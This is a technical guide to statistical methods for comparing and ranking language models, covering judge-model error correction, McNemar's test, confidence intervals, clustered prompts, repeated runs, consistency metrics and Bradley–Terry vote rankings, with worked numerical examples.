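Adding more models as reviewers doesn't solve this. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models classified students' difficulties in 100 items from mathematics tutoring sessions. The models agreed with one another at 0.76 to 0.78, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They agreed with the consensus of human raters at only 0.52 to 0.60, and a majority vote of the three reached 0.57.

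Asking a model to argue against its own view may not help either. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examined medical questions on which eight candidate answers all agreed. According to the keys, 13% to 22% of these unanimous answers were wrong on three tests and 79% on a harder one, though the keys themselves may be wrong in some cases. When the researchers told the model to play devil's advocate, it didn't change any of 746 unanimous answers.

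Giving the model evidence against its answer worked better. The model then changed 14% to 27% of its wrong answers and only 3% to 6% of its right ones. It still kept most of its wrong answers, so an answer it doesn't change may be wrong. But if a model changes its answer after reading a relevant source, the evaluator has a reason to look at the question again.

As with grading, the reviewing model should not be one of the models being compared. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues describe the same precaution in medicine, where researchers who combine several tests into a reference leave out the test they are evaluating.

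Epoch AI sensibly has models flag problems on FrontierMath and people decide what to change. For each flag, the model should supply something a person can check, such as a calculation, a counterexample or a passage from a current source. People should also review a random sample of the keys that the model did not flag, because reading only the flags would catch its false alarms but none of the errors it missed.

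## Combine results over enough prompts

Rechecking the answer key can show that GPT-5 answered the pairs problem correctly, but not that it is a better model than one that stopped at four pairs. Suppose the better of two models wins 55% of the prompts on which they differ, and that beforehand either model is equally likely to be the better one. A single win raises the chance that the winner is the better model from 50% to 55%, and six wins in a row raise it to 77%.

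A win on one prompt is even weaker evidence if the evaluator picked the prompt after reading the answers. If two equally good models differ on 100 out of 1,000 prompts, each will win about 50, so the evaluator can find a striking win for either one. The evaluator therefore has to choose the prompts before reading the answers and count every result.

### Count the discordant prompts

A prompt is discordant if one model gets it right and the other gets it wrong. Prompts that both models get right, or both get wrong, give no sign of which is better. If the two are equally good, each discordant prompt is like the toss of a fair coin. McNemar's exact test uses this to work out how surprising the result is:

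1. Count the discordant prompts that each model won.
2. Find the chance that a fair coin, tossed once for each discordant prompt, would give the winner's count or more.
3. Double it, because an equally uneven split in the other direction would have been just as surprising.

The result is the p-value. Researchers conventionally treat a difference as statistically significant if p is below 0.05. Five wins out of five give 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.0625, and six out of six give 0.031, so a model with no losses needs at least six wins. It needs at least eight wins if it loses once and fifteen if it loses five times.

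In *PriorProof*, Somani (2026) used the test to compare two ways of spotting unusual proofs. PriorProof is a program that scores how far a Lean proof departs from the methods used for similar theorems. Three mathematicians judged which proof in each of 76 pairs took the less standard route. PriorProof matched the majority's choice on 53 pairs, and the best language model set-up, which didn't use that score, matched it on 60.

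The model leads by about 9 percentage points. But both methods were right on 45 pairs and both were wrong on 8, so the comparison depends on the other 23, where the model alone was right on 15 and PriorProof alone on 8. The p-value is 0.210, so two equally good methods would split 23 pairs at least this unevenly about a fifth of the time. Somani concludes that the difference is not established, but the result doesn't show that the methods are equally good either. If the same 15-to-8 ratio had held over twice as many pairs, p would have been 0.054, and over three times as many it would have been about 0.02.

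The mathematicians made 100 comparisons because 12 of the pairs appeared three times to check whether their judgments were consistent. Somani counted each of those pairs once, since repeated judgments of the same pair are not independent. The language model was less consistent than its score suggests, changing its choice on 17 of the 100 comparisons when Somani ran it again with identical settings.

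### Work out the margin of error

A p-value doesn't give the size of a lead or its uncertainty. Much of the current practice for measuring these comes from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), which treats the questions in a test as a sample from a much larger population of possible questions. The standard error is how much a result would typically vary from one such sample to another. The lead plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval.

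For two models that answer each of n prompts once, with W wins for one and L for the other, the standard error of the lead is:

√[W + L − (W − L)²/n] / n

Suppose two models answer 1,000 prompts with these results:

| | Model B right | Model B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model A right | 760 | 60 |
| Model A wrong | 40 | 140 |

Model A scores 82% and model B 80%. The standard error of the difference is √(100 − 0.4)/1,000, or 1.0 percentage point, so A's lead is 2 points, plus or minus 2.0.

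Someone with only the two scores would have to treat them as independent and add their variances. The standard error would then be √[(0.82 × 0.18 + 0.80 × 0.20)/1,000], or 1.75 points, and the lead would be 2 points plus or minus 3.4.

Pairing narrows the interval because the two models get mostly the same prompts wrong. If their errors were independent, they would differ on about 308 prompts instead of 100, and the paired margin would also be 3.4 points. Correlated errors therefore help in a paired comparison, even though they make a majority vote less reliable.

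The paired interval runs from 0.04 to 3.96 points, which just excludes zero, but McNemar's exact test on the same data gives a p-value of about 0.057, which just misses significance. The two methods give different results because the interval uses a smooth approximation to the coin-toss probabilities. An evaluator should choose the method before seeing the results and call a case like this borderline whichever side of the threshold it falls on.

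Counting how many tests each model won can be misleading if it ignores the margins. In an invented example, Miller compares two models called Galleon and Dreadnought:

| Test | Questions | Galleon's lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | +2.5 points | +1.2 to +3.8 |
| HumanEval | 164 | −3.1 points | −7.2 to +1.0 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | −2.7 points | −6.1 to +0.7 |

Dreadnought wins two tests out of three, and by larger margins. But the only lead that chance can't easily explain is Galleon's on MATH.

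The usual formula gives margins of error that are too narrow on small tests. A model that answers all 20 questions correctly would get a standard error of zero, as if its true accuracy were certain to be 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured the problem by simulating tests with a known true accuracy. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they did so even less often.

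For a single model's score, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, a formula from 1927 that standard statistical software includes. It puts the accuracy of the model with 20 right answers between 84% and 100%.

The same problem affects paired comparisons. If one model wins on five of 20 prompts and ties on the other 15, the formula above gives it a lead of 25 points, plus or minus 19. That seems to rule out equal models, but McNemar's exact test gives a p-value of 0.0625, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold. For small paired comparisons, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method, which starts with a range of plausible accuracies and updates it with the results. It also gives the probability that one model is better, which is often what the reader wants to know.

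### Decide how many prompts to use

An evaluator can estimate the number of prompts before running the test. Let d be the share of prompts expected to be discordant and δ the smallest lead worth detecting, both as proportions. For right-or-wrong answers, Miller's sample-size formula becomes:

n = 7.85 × (d − δ²) / δ²

With this many prompts, a true lead of δ has an 80% chance of reaching significance at the 0.05 level. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance.

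In the example with 60 wins and 40 losses, d is 0.10 and δ is 0.02, so the evaluator needed about 1,950 prompts. With only 1,000, a true lead of 2 points would reach significance about half the time. Detecting smaller leads quickly becomes expensive:

| True lead | Prompts needed if 10% are discordant | If 30% are discordant |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 310 | 930 |
| 3 points | 860 | 2,600 |
| 2 points | 1,950 | 5,900 |
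| 1 point | 7,800 | 23,500 |

The formula also shows how large a lead an existing test is likely to detect. After Epoch AI's corrections, 338 of the original FrontierMath problems remain. If two models differ on 10% of them, the true lead has to be nearly 5 percentage points before the test is likely to detect it.

In one of Miller's examples, a test needs 969 questions to detect a 3-point lead, and Miller suggests that new tests have at least 1,000. The figure of 969 assumes that each score is the exact probability of a right answer, with no random variation from sampling. If each model answered each question once, with as much random variation as in another of Miller's examples, the same test would need about 3,900 questions.

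### Allow for prompts that are not independent

These formulas assume that each prompt is a separate piece of evidence. But test makers often write several prompts about one passage, or make variants of a template by changing names and numbers. A model that misinterprets the template may get every variant wrong.

The formula for the effective number of votes from correlated models also applies to related prompts. If 200 templates have five variants each, and variants of the same template have a correlation of 0.5, each template counts as 5/(1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.67, independent prompts. The 1,000 prompts then count as about 333 independent ones.

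Miller calculated the effect on real tests with Anthropic's models. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error of a model's score, from 0.44 to 1.34 points, so the questions gave only about as much precision as 1,040 independent ones. MGSM has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, and its 2,500 prompts gave about as much precision as 700 independent ones. On RACE-H, which has three or four questions per passage, the standard error rose by only about a tenth.

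When comparing two models, what matters is the correlation between their differences on related prompts, which may be higher or lower than the correlation between one model's scores. Miller gives a formula that uses the differences directly:

1. Subtract model B's score from model A's on each prompt, and then subtract the average lead.
2. Add up the results within each cluster.
3. Square each cluster's total and add up the squares.
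4. Take the square root and divide by the number of prompts.

Suppose the 1,000 prompts with 60 wins and 40 losses consist of 200 templates with five variants each. If the differences have a correlation of 0.5 within each template, the margin of error grows from 2.0 to 3.4 points. In the extreme case where every variant of a template gives the same result, there are effectively 12 wins and 8 losses, and McNemar's exact test gives a p-value of 0.50.

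Repeated runs of one prompt also form a cluster. In *We Fixed the Scorer First*, Kwon (2026) used eight cases, each with a planted defect, to test ways of reviewing code with AI. Each set-up reviewed every case three times. A set-up that made two passes over the code found the defect in 22 of its 24 reviews, and one that made a single pass found it in 14. A test that treats each set-up's 24 reviews as independent gives a p-value of 0.017.

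However, the three reviews of a case usually had the same outcome. Across the four set-ups, all three reviews found the defect or all three missed it in 21 of the 32 combinations of case and set-up. Counted by case, the two-pass set-up did better on five and tied on three, so the p-value is 0.0625, the same as for any five wins out of five. Kwon concluded that the study could not distinguish the two set-ups and that a better study would need 12 to 25 cases, not more reviews of the same eight.

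### Add prompts or add runs

Results vary partly because the evaluator could have chosen different prompts, and partly because a model can answer the same prompt differently on each run. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls these data noise and prediction noise. With N prompts and R runs of each:

variance of the result = (variance between prompts + variance between runs / R) / N

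Using more prompts reduces both parts, but running each prompt more times reduces only the second. If new prompts are unlimited, it is always best to use every run on a new prompt. Good prompts are usually scarce, though, and then the value of extra runs depends on which part is larger.

The table shows two invented comparisons, each with a total variance of 0.18 for one run. In the first, the difference between the models varies mostly from run to run (0.16, with 0.02 between prompts). In the second, it varies mostly from prompt to prompt (0.15, with 0.03 between runs).

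| Design | Margin when runs vary most | Margin when prompts vary most |
|---|---|---|
| 200 prompts, one run each | ±5.9 points | ±5.9 points |
| 200 prompts, five runs each | ±3.2 points | ±5.5 points |
| 1,000 prompts, one run each | ±2.6 points | ±2.6 points |

The first pattern is likely when the models are closely related, such as two versions of one model. The same prompts are hard for both, so pairing removes most of the data noise and leaves the prediction noise, which extra runs can reduce.

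When you measure one model's score, extra runs often help less. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, five times with each of two prompts. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Even unlimited runs would therefore have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the typical model and 23% at most. The researchers used a fairly low temperature of 0.3 where the service allowed it, and a higher one would probably make extra runs more useful.

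They also give a formula for the best number of runs:

R = √[(variance between runs / variance between prompts) × (cost of a new prompt / cost of one answer)]

In their data, the ratio of the variances was about 0.28. If it costs $10 to write and check a problem and 10 cents to get an answer, the best number of runs per prompt is √(0.28 × 100), or about five. The exact number matters little. It is more important to use at least two, because with one run per prompt you can't tell how much of the variance comes from each source. Zhou and colleagues suggest a pilot with two or three runs per prompt.

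A common mistake is to pool all the runs as if each were a new prompt. For a model run five times on each of 99 problems, this treats 495 related results as independent. Zhou and colleagues found that the resulting interval was about half as wide as it should be for predicting performance on new problems. It was also about twice as wide as it should be for performance on the same 99 problems, because pooling counts lasting differences in difficulty as random variation. With correct intervals for new problems, the data were not enough to distinguish the two models in 12 of the 15 neighboring pairs in their ranking.

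An evaluator therefore has to say whether the target is performance on the fixed questions or on the wider population of similar questions. According to ExecutiveGov, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call the first "benchmark accuracy" and the second "generalized accuracy" in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US standards agency NIST. A claim that one model is better at mathematics is about generalized accuracy.

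Sometimes differences between questions cause more variation than prompt wording or repeated runs. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, measured the sources of variation on two tests. On MMLU, differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance of the average score, and prompt wording for less than 3%. Spending the budget on three runs per question gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of adding questions first. Once all the available questions had been used, adding new wordings cut the error by about half.

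On a safety test graded by judge models, the choice of judge accounted for 44% of the variance, and disagreements between judges about particular items accounted for another 17%. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Adding two more wordings and running everything eight times cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

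*Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) recommends collecting more answers from the models before doing more judging. This seems to conflict with Messing's results, but the two measured different things. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* had the same three judges grade the answers again, while Messing used different models as judges. Together, the results suggest that asking the same judge again adds little, while adding a different model as a second judge can add a lot.

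### Check whether rewording changes the answers or only the grades

Rewording a prompt can greatly change a model's score, but the grading method may cause much of that change. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models questions from six tests in 12 wordings each. For the multiple-choice tests, the traditional grading method ignores the model's written reply and counts the option the model gives the highest probability as its answer.

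With this method, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 on ARC-Challenge, a school science test, ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the wording, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a judge model graded the written replies instead, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. The ranking of the four open models also became steadier, with the average rank correlation between two wordings rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

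On the MATH test, a program that could recognize equivalent expressions gave scores about as stable as a judge model's, so a judge model isn't the only remedy.

Hua and colleagues conclude that modern models are more robust to wording than earlier work suggested. This is true of the models' average scores but less true of their individual answers. People checked samples of 50 questions from each test and found that the answers to all 12 wordings were either all right or all wrong for 86% of the ARC-Challenge questions and 52% of the harder GPQA Diamond questions. On the rest, the wording changed whether the model was right, but the gains and losses largely canceled out in the average.

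For the same reason, one wording is a poor guide to which questions are hard for a model. *Measured or Real?* (2026) tested models on 2,365 easier science questions in 32 configurations, which varied the wording, the order of the options and the number of worked examples. It used a reliability scale on which 1 means that the differences between questions are entirely lasting ones. With a single configuration, no model's reliability was above 0.65. Averaging all 32 raised it to at least 0.85 for every model that did better than chance. An evaluator who finds one surprising failure should therefore try several wordings before saying the model can't answer the question.

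### Choose between average accuracy and consistency

Two models with the same average accuracy can differ greatly in how reliable they are. Suppose one is always right on 80% of prompts and always wrong on the rest, while the other has an 80% chance of being right on every prompt, independently on each run:

| Invented model | Average accuracy | Right at least once in four runs | Right in all four runs |
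|---|---|---|---|
| Always right or always wrong | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 80% chance on every prompt | 80% | 99.8% | 41% |

The average estimates how often a single answer will be right, which matters to someone who asks many different questions once each. The share of prompts with at least one right answer is useful if something, such as a program test, can pick out the right one. The share of prompts with only right answers matters when software repeats a task many times and nobody checks the results.

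*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured all three on tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The test has 544 prompts, grouped into 136 families of four closely related variants. On a single try, the five best of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time. For every family, each of the five could produce right answers within four tries. But when a model had to get every variant right on all four runs, the five averaged 85.8%. The best score was 92.4%, achieved by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra according to *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026).

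Accuracy drops from about 97% of answers to 86% of families partly because a family counts as right only if all 16 of its answers are right. If errors fell at random, a model that was right 97% of the time would get all 16 right in only 61% of families. The actual figure of 86% implies that the errors were concentrated in about 19 of the 136 families, where the models still got about four out of five answers right. Most of the wrong answers (73%) involved visual perception.

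These figures don't show how often models fail on easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries. The consistency score is also less precise than you might expect from the number of prompts. With 136 families, a score of 86% has a margin of error of about 6 points, so small differences between the leading models may be due to chance.

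Average accuracy and consistency can rank models differently. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked ten models whether 30 contracts supported, contradicted or did not mention a particular statement. They presented each request in four ways, three times each, so each model gave 12 answers per contract. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right on 82% of its answers and GPT-6 Astra on 76%, but Astra got all 12 answers right for 22 contracts and Haiku for 19. With 30 contracts, a difference of three could easily be chance.

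Changing the request also affected more answers than the average scores suggested. When the researchers showed Qwen 3.5 9B, one of the smaller models, the other statements about the contract too, it changed 15 of its 90 answers. Eight went from wrong to right and seven from right to wrong, so its score rose by one answer.

Astra gave the same answer every time on 28 of the 30 contracts, but six of those answers were wrong. Claude Sonnet 5 did so on 25 contracts, and only one of those answers was wrong. A consistency score should therefore count only the prompts on which the model is consistently right.

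## Turn the comparisons into a ranking

Ranking models by score can put the wrong model first if grading errors affect some models more than others.

### When grading errors change the order

Suppose model A answers 76% of prompts correctly and model B answers 80% correctly. A judge model marks 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones as correct. If these rates apply to both models, A scores 0.76 × 0.95 + 0.24 × 0.20, or 77%, and B scores 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.20, or 80%. The gap shrinks from 4 points to 3, but B still ranks higher.

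A grader's sensitivity is the share of right answers it accepts, and its specificity is the share of wrong answers it rejects. If both are the same for every model, the measured gap between two models is the true gap multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). Here that factor is 0.95 + 0.80 − 1, or 0.75. As long as the factor is above zero, only chance can put the models in the wrong order.

Suppose B phrases many of its answers unusually, and the judge accepts only 85% of B's right answers because it tends to reject unfamiliar ones. B's score falls to 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.20, or 72%, and A leads by 5 points. If the judge accepts 95% of A's right answers, B falls behind whenever the judge accepts less than 91.25% of B's. Adding more prompts only makes the evaluator more confident in the wrong ranking.

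Medical researchers find a similar pattern when they compare two new diagnostic tests against an imperfect reference test. In *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, Menten and Lesaffre (2015) simulated such comparisons and found that the bias in the difference between the tests was often fairly small, and was large only when one test's errors were strongly correlated with the reference's and the other's were not. A comparison can be biased in the same way when a judge grades a model from its own family against an unrelated one. By contrast, removing the doubtful questions in the medical audit hardly changed the ranking, partly because many of them had affected every model alike.

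*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that a weak judge can even reverse a ranking on yes/no questions. The judge in the earlier example is right on 80% of questions and accepts only answers that match its own. Suppose that, out of 1,000 questions, models C and D both get the same 800 right as the judge. C also gets 50 of the other 200 right, and D gets 100 of them right. The judge rejects these extra right answers and accepts the models' remaining mistakes, which match its own. C therefore scores 95% and D scores 90%, although D is more accurate.

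High agreement between a judge and human experts doesn't rule this out. If they agree on 90% of a model's answers, the judge's score for that model can be up to 10 points too high or too low. In the worst case, the judge could reverse a true gap of almost 20 points between two models. At 99% agreement, it could still reverse a gap of almost 2 points, which is as large as many gaps between leading models.

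### Correct each model's score with its own error rates

If the evaluator knows the judge's error rates, the Rogan–Gladen correction, a formula from 1978, recovers the true accuracy:

corrected score = (observed score + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For A, this gives (0.77 + 0.80 − 1)/(0.95 + 0.80 − 1), or 76%. An evaluator who measured the judge's error rates on A's answers might be tempted to use them for B as well:

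| | Judge's score | Corrected with A's rates | Corrected with the model's own rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 77% | 76% | 76% |
| Model B | 72% | 69% | 80% |

Using A's rates for both models leaves the order wrong and widens A's lead from 5 points to almost 7. Using B's own sensitivity of 85% for B gives 0.52/0.65, or 80%, which puts the models in the right order.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction for judge models. The evaluator estimates the judge's error rates from a calibration set, a sample of answers that both people and the judge have graded. The share of right answers can differ between the calibration set and the test, but the judge has to make errors at the same rates on both. That condition fails if the set contains only A's answers and the evaluator applies those rates to B.

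Lee and colleagues suggest measuring separate error rates for different kinds of answers, such as short and long ones. An evaluator could do the same for ordinary and unusual phrasing. For example, the judge might accept 95% of right answers with ordinary phrasing and 70% of those with unusual phrasing. If 40% of B's right answers have unusual phrasing, the judge would accept 85% of B's right answers overall (0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 70%). With ten models to rank, the evaluator would need two sets of error rates instead of ten. This works only if the grouping captures whatever makes the judge reject right answers.

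Corrections add uncertainty because the error rates are themselves estimates. Suppose experts check 200 random answers from each model, using different prompts for the two models, and the judge grades an unlimited number. The possible methods would give these results on average:

| Method | Estimated gap | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's grades alone | A ahead by 5 points | almost none |
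| Rogan–Gladen, with each model's own rates | B ahead by 4 points | ±9.3 points |
| Experts' 400 grades alone | B ahead by 4 points | ±8.1 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | B ahead by 4 points | ±5.9 points |

The judge's grades alone give the most precise result, but it is biased. The Rogan–Gladen correction removes the bias, but the corrected result is less precise here than the one from the experts' grades alone. Lee and colleagues calculate that if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, they have to be above about 85% for the correction to beat the experts' grades alone. At 90%, it does so only for models that are between 17% and 83% accurate.

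Prediction-powered inference starts with the judge's score and adds the average difference between the experts' and the judge's grades on the checked answers. For B, the experts accept 80% of those answers on average and the judge accepts 72%, so the method adds 8 points. The version in the table also gives the judge's grades less weight when they track the experts' grades poorly. Lee and colleagues point out that this method is biased if the share of right answers differs between the checked answers and the test. Checking a random sample of the test answers avoids this bias.

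These margins are all too large to establish a 4-point lead, and a judge can help only to a limited extent. Dorner and colleagues proved that if a judge is no more accurate at grading than the model is at answering, adding any number of its grades to a set of expert grades helps at most as much as doubling the number of expert grades. The proof covers right-or-wrong grades, randomly chosen answers and methods that give unbiased estimates.

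In the example, the judge is better at grading than either model is at answering. It grades 91% of A's answers correctly, so 200 expert grades combined with the judge's grades estimate A's score as precisely as about 475 expert grades alone. It grades only 84% of B's answers correctly, so for B the equivalent is about 300. B's unusual phrasing therefore makes its score harder to estimate, even after the correction.

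The limit is less strict when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. If the judge makes a quarter as many mistakes as the model, each expert grade could be worth up to eight. This is another reason to give the judge a verified reference answer.

### More labels or better labels

When people supply the answer key, evaluators often collect several labels for each question and take the majority. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, argue that this usually wastes labels if the aim is to find the better of two models. They proved that, for questions with two possible answers and a large enough labeling budget, it is better to label more questions once each.

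Suppose an evaluator can afford 3,000 labels, each with an 80% chance of being right. The better model alone is right on 6% of questions, and the worse model alone on 4%, so the true lead is 2 points:

| | One label on each of 3,000 questions | Three labels on each of 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the key | 80% | 89.6% |
| Expected lead of the better model | 1.2 points | 1.6 points |
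| Standard error of the lead | 0.6 points | 1.0 points |
| Chance that the better model comes first | 98% | 94% |

Taking the majority of three labels multiplies the expected lead by at most 1.5. Tripling the number of questions divides the standard error by √3, or about 1.73, so it helps more.

The advice assumes that each label is right more than half the time and that new questions cost almost nothing apart from the labels. The second assumption often fails for difficult tests, where writing a question can cost far more than labeling it. The advice also applies only to finding out which model is better. An evaluator who wants to know how accurate a model is needs more accurate labels, because random mistakes in the labels pull the model's score toward 50%.

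The assumption most likely to fail with unusual answers is that label errors don't favor the worse model. This requires the labels to be at least as accurate on questions that only the better model gets right as on questions that only the worse model gets right. But the better model may be ahead because it correctly answers questions that most people get wrong.

Suppose the labels are 70% accurate on the questions that only the better model gets right, and 90% accurate on those that only the worse model gets right. With one label per question, the better model's expected lead is 0.4 × 6 − 0.8 × 4, or −0.8 points, so the worse model leads. Labeling more questions this way would only make that result more certain. With three labels per question, the worse model still leads by 0.4 points, but with five, the better model leads by 0.1.

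Extra labels help here because each labeler is independently right more than half the time. If most labelers share a misconception, the evaluator needs better-informed labelers rather than more labels. Dorner and Hardt recommend first collecting several labels for a small sample, to learn about disagreements and improve the instructions or the choice of labelers. Experts should also check part of that sample for shared misconceptions.

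### Rank models from pairwise votes

When every model answers every prompt and there is a ground truth, the evaluator can rank the models by accuracy. On sites such as Chatbot Arena, each vote compares only two models, and some pairs may rarely meet. The usual way to combine such votes is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model a strength, θ. The probability that model i beats model j is:

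P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

A program then finds the strengths that make the observed votes most probable. Only the differences between strengths matter, so the site fixes one model's score and measures the others against it.

Suppose 100 people compare models A and B. A wins 45 votes, B wins 25 and 30 are ties. Chatbot Arena counts each win as two wins and each tie as one win for each model, according to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025). A therefore has 120 wins and B has 80, so A wins 60%. The difference in strength is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41.

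If B also beats a third model, C, 60% of the time, the difference between A and C is 0.81. The formula then predicts that A would beat C 69% of the time, even if the two have never been compared directly.

This prediction assumes that one number can describe a model's strength on every kind of prompt. Suppose A wins 70% of votes against another model on programming prompts and 40% on poetry prompts. A wins 55% overall if half the prompts are about programming and half about poetry, but only 46% if a fifth are about programming and the rest about poetry. Which model ranks higher therefore depends on what visitors ask.

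The strengths also measure what voters prefer, which may not be the more accurate answer. Suppose B alone is right on 12% of prompts and A alone is right on 8%. On those prompts, voters pick the right answer 60% of the time. On the other 80%, the answers are equally accurate, and voters choose A's 55% of the time because they like its style. A then gets 0.80 × 0.55 + 0.12 × 0.40 + 0.08 × 0.60, or 53.6%, of the votes. A ranks higher even though B's accuracy is 4 percentage points higher, and collecting more votes won't change that.

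### A few votes can decide who comes first

Huang and colleagues tested how many votes someone would have to remove to change the top model in a ranking. Trying every combination would take too long, so they estimated each vote's influence, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the ranking. The recalculation confirms every change they report, but the method can miss others.

| Ranking | Votes removed to change the top model | Share of votes |
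|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena, votes by a judge model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena (building web pages) | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena (answers using web search) | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, expert votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

In the Chatbot Arena data, removing two votes moved the second-placed version of GPT-4 ahead of the first-placed version. In those votes, the second-placed version had lost to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Upsets like these have a large influence because the Bradley–Terry model already gives the stronger model a high probability of winning. If a model has a 95% chance of beating a weak opponent, one loss lowers its estimated strength about as much as 19 wins raise it.

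GPT-5.1 judged both votes to be different from what a typical user would prefer. The votes may still be right, since a weak model sometimes gives the better answer. An evaluator should read the votes that decide a ranking, but shouldn't remove them just because the result is surprising.

The test looks for the worst possible choice of votes to remove, and removing two votes at random would almost never have changed the leader. Even a statistically significant lead can depend on a small share of the data. If two models differ on 5,000 out of 50,000 prompts, a lead of 140 wins is just significant, and removing 141 of the winner's wins, or 0.28% of the prompts, would reverse it. But a lead that depends on two votes out of 57,477 is so small that the evaluator should report a tie.

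Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more robust because it uses expert voters and 80 carefully written questions. It also compares only six models, and larger gaps between them could partly explain this. Using a judge model instead of people did not consistently make rankings more or less stable.

### What a ranking can support

Moritz Hardt, a coauthor of both studies by Dorner, is a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. He believes benchmarks are fundamentally broken but can be fixed, and calls them "the mistake that made machine learning", according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (October 2026).

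A ranking can be reliable even when the scores behind it are not. Dorner and Hardt cite earlier work in which researchers followed the original procedure to build a new test set for ImageNet, an image recognition benchmark. The models were less accurate on the new images, but their order hardly changed. Stanford AIMS Lab's *compass and certificate* similarly distinguishes two uses of a benchmark, each of which needs its own evidence: as a compass, to find out which direction is better, and as a certificate that a model has reached a certain level.

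The ImageNet result may not carry over to language models. According to the institute's page on Hardt's book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, evaluators no longer know or control what a model saw in training. If one model was trained on material more like the test, the ranking may reflect that training. A ranking is therefore good evidence of which model did better on a particular test, but weaker evidence of which would do better on other work.

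### Report ties and uncertainty

Suppose four models answer the same 1,000 prompts, and two different judges grade all the answers. The paired standard error of each lead is 1.0 point, as in the earlier example of two models that differed on 100 prompts:

| Model | First judge's score | Possible ranks | Second judge's score | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 84% | 1–2 | 82% | 1–3 |
| Q | 82% | 1–3 | 83% | 1–2 |
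| R | 81% | 2–3 | 80% | 2–3 |
| S | 76% | 4 | 75% | 4 |

The evaluator first has to allow for the number of comparisons. Four models form six pairs, and each pair is another chance to mistake luck for a real difference. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the usual 0.05 threshold by six. The standard error here is one point, so a lead then has to exceed 2.6 points instead of 1.96. Ten models form 45 pairs, and the required lead rises to 3.3 points.

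A model's best possible rank is one more than the number of models clearly ahead of it. Its worst possible rank is the total number of models minus the number clearly behind it. Under the first judge, P is clearly ahead of R and S but not Q, so its rank is 1 or 2. Q is clearly ahead only of S, and no model is clearly ahead of Q, so its rank could be 1, 2 or 3.

Reporting each model's possible ranks avoids sorting the models into groups of equals. Such groups would be misleading here because P is tied with Q, and Q is tied with R, but P is clearly ahead of R.

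When a ranking is based on votes, the evaluator can use a bootstrap to estimate how much each model's rank could vary. The evaluator draws a new set of votes at random from the original ones, allowing repeats, recalculates the ranking, and does this 1,000 times. The middle 95% of a model's ranks gives an interval for its rank. Votes from the same person or on the same prompt should be drawn together, as a cluster.

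These intervals reflect only random error, so a biased judge can produce a precise ranking in the wrong order. The evaluator should also report results from a second judge, preferably from a different model family. In the table, both judges rank S last, but one ranks P first and the other ranks Q first. The evaluator can report that S is the weakest of the four on these prompts and that there is no clear winner.

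If two judges clearly rank the same two models in opposite orders, as could happen with A and B, averaging their scores would hide the disagreement. The evaluator should have experts check a random sample of each model's answers, and leave the order open until those checks establish it.
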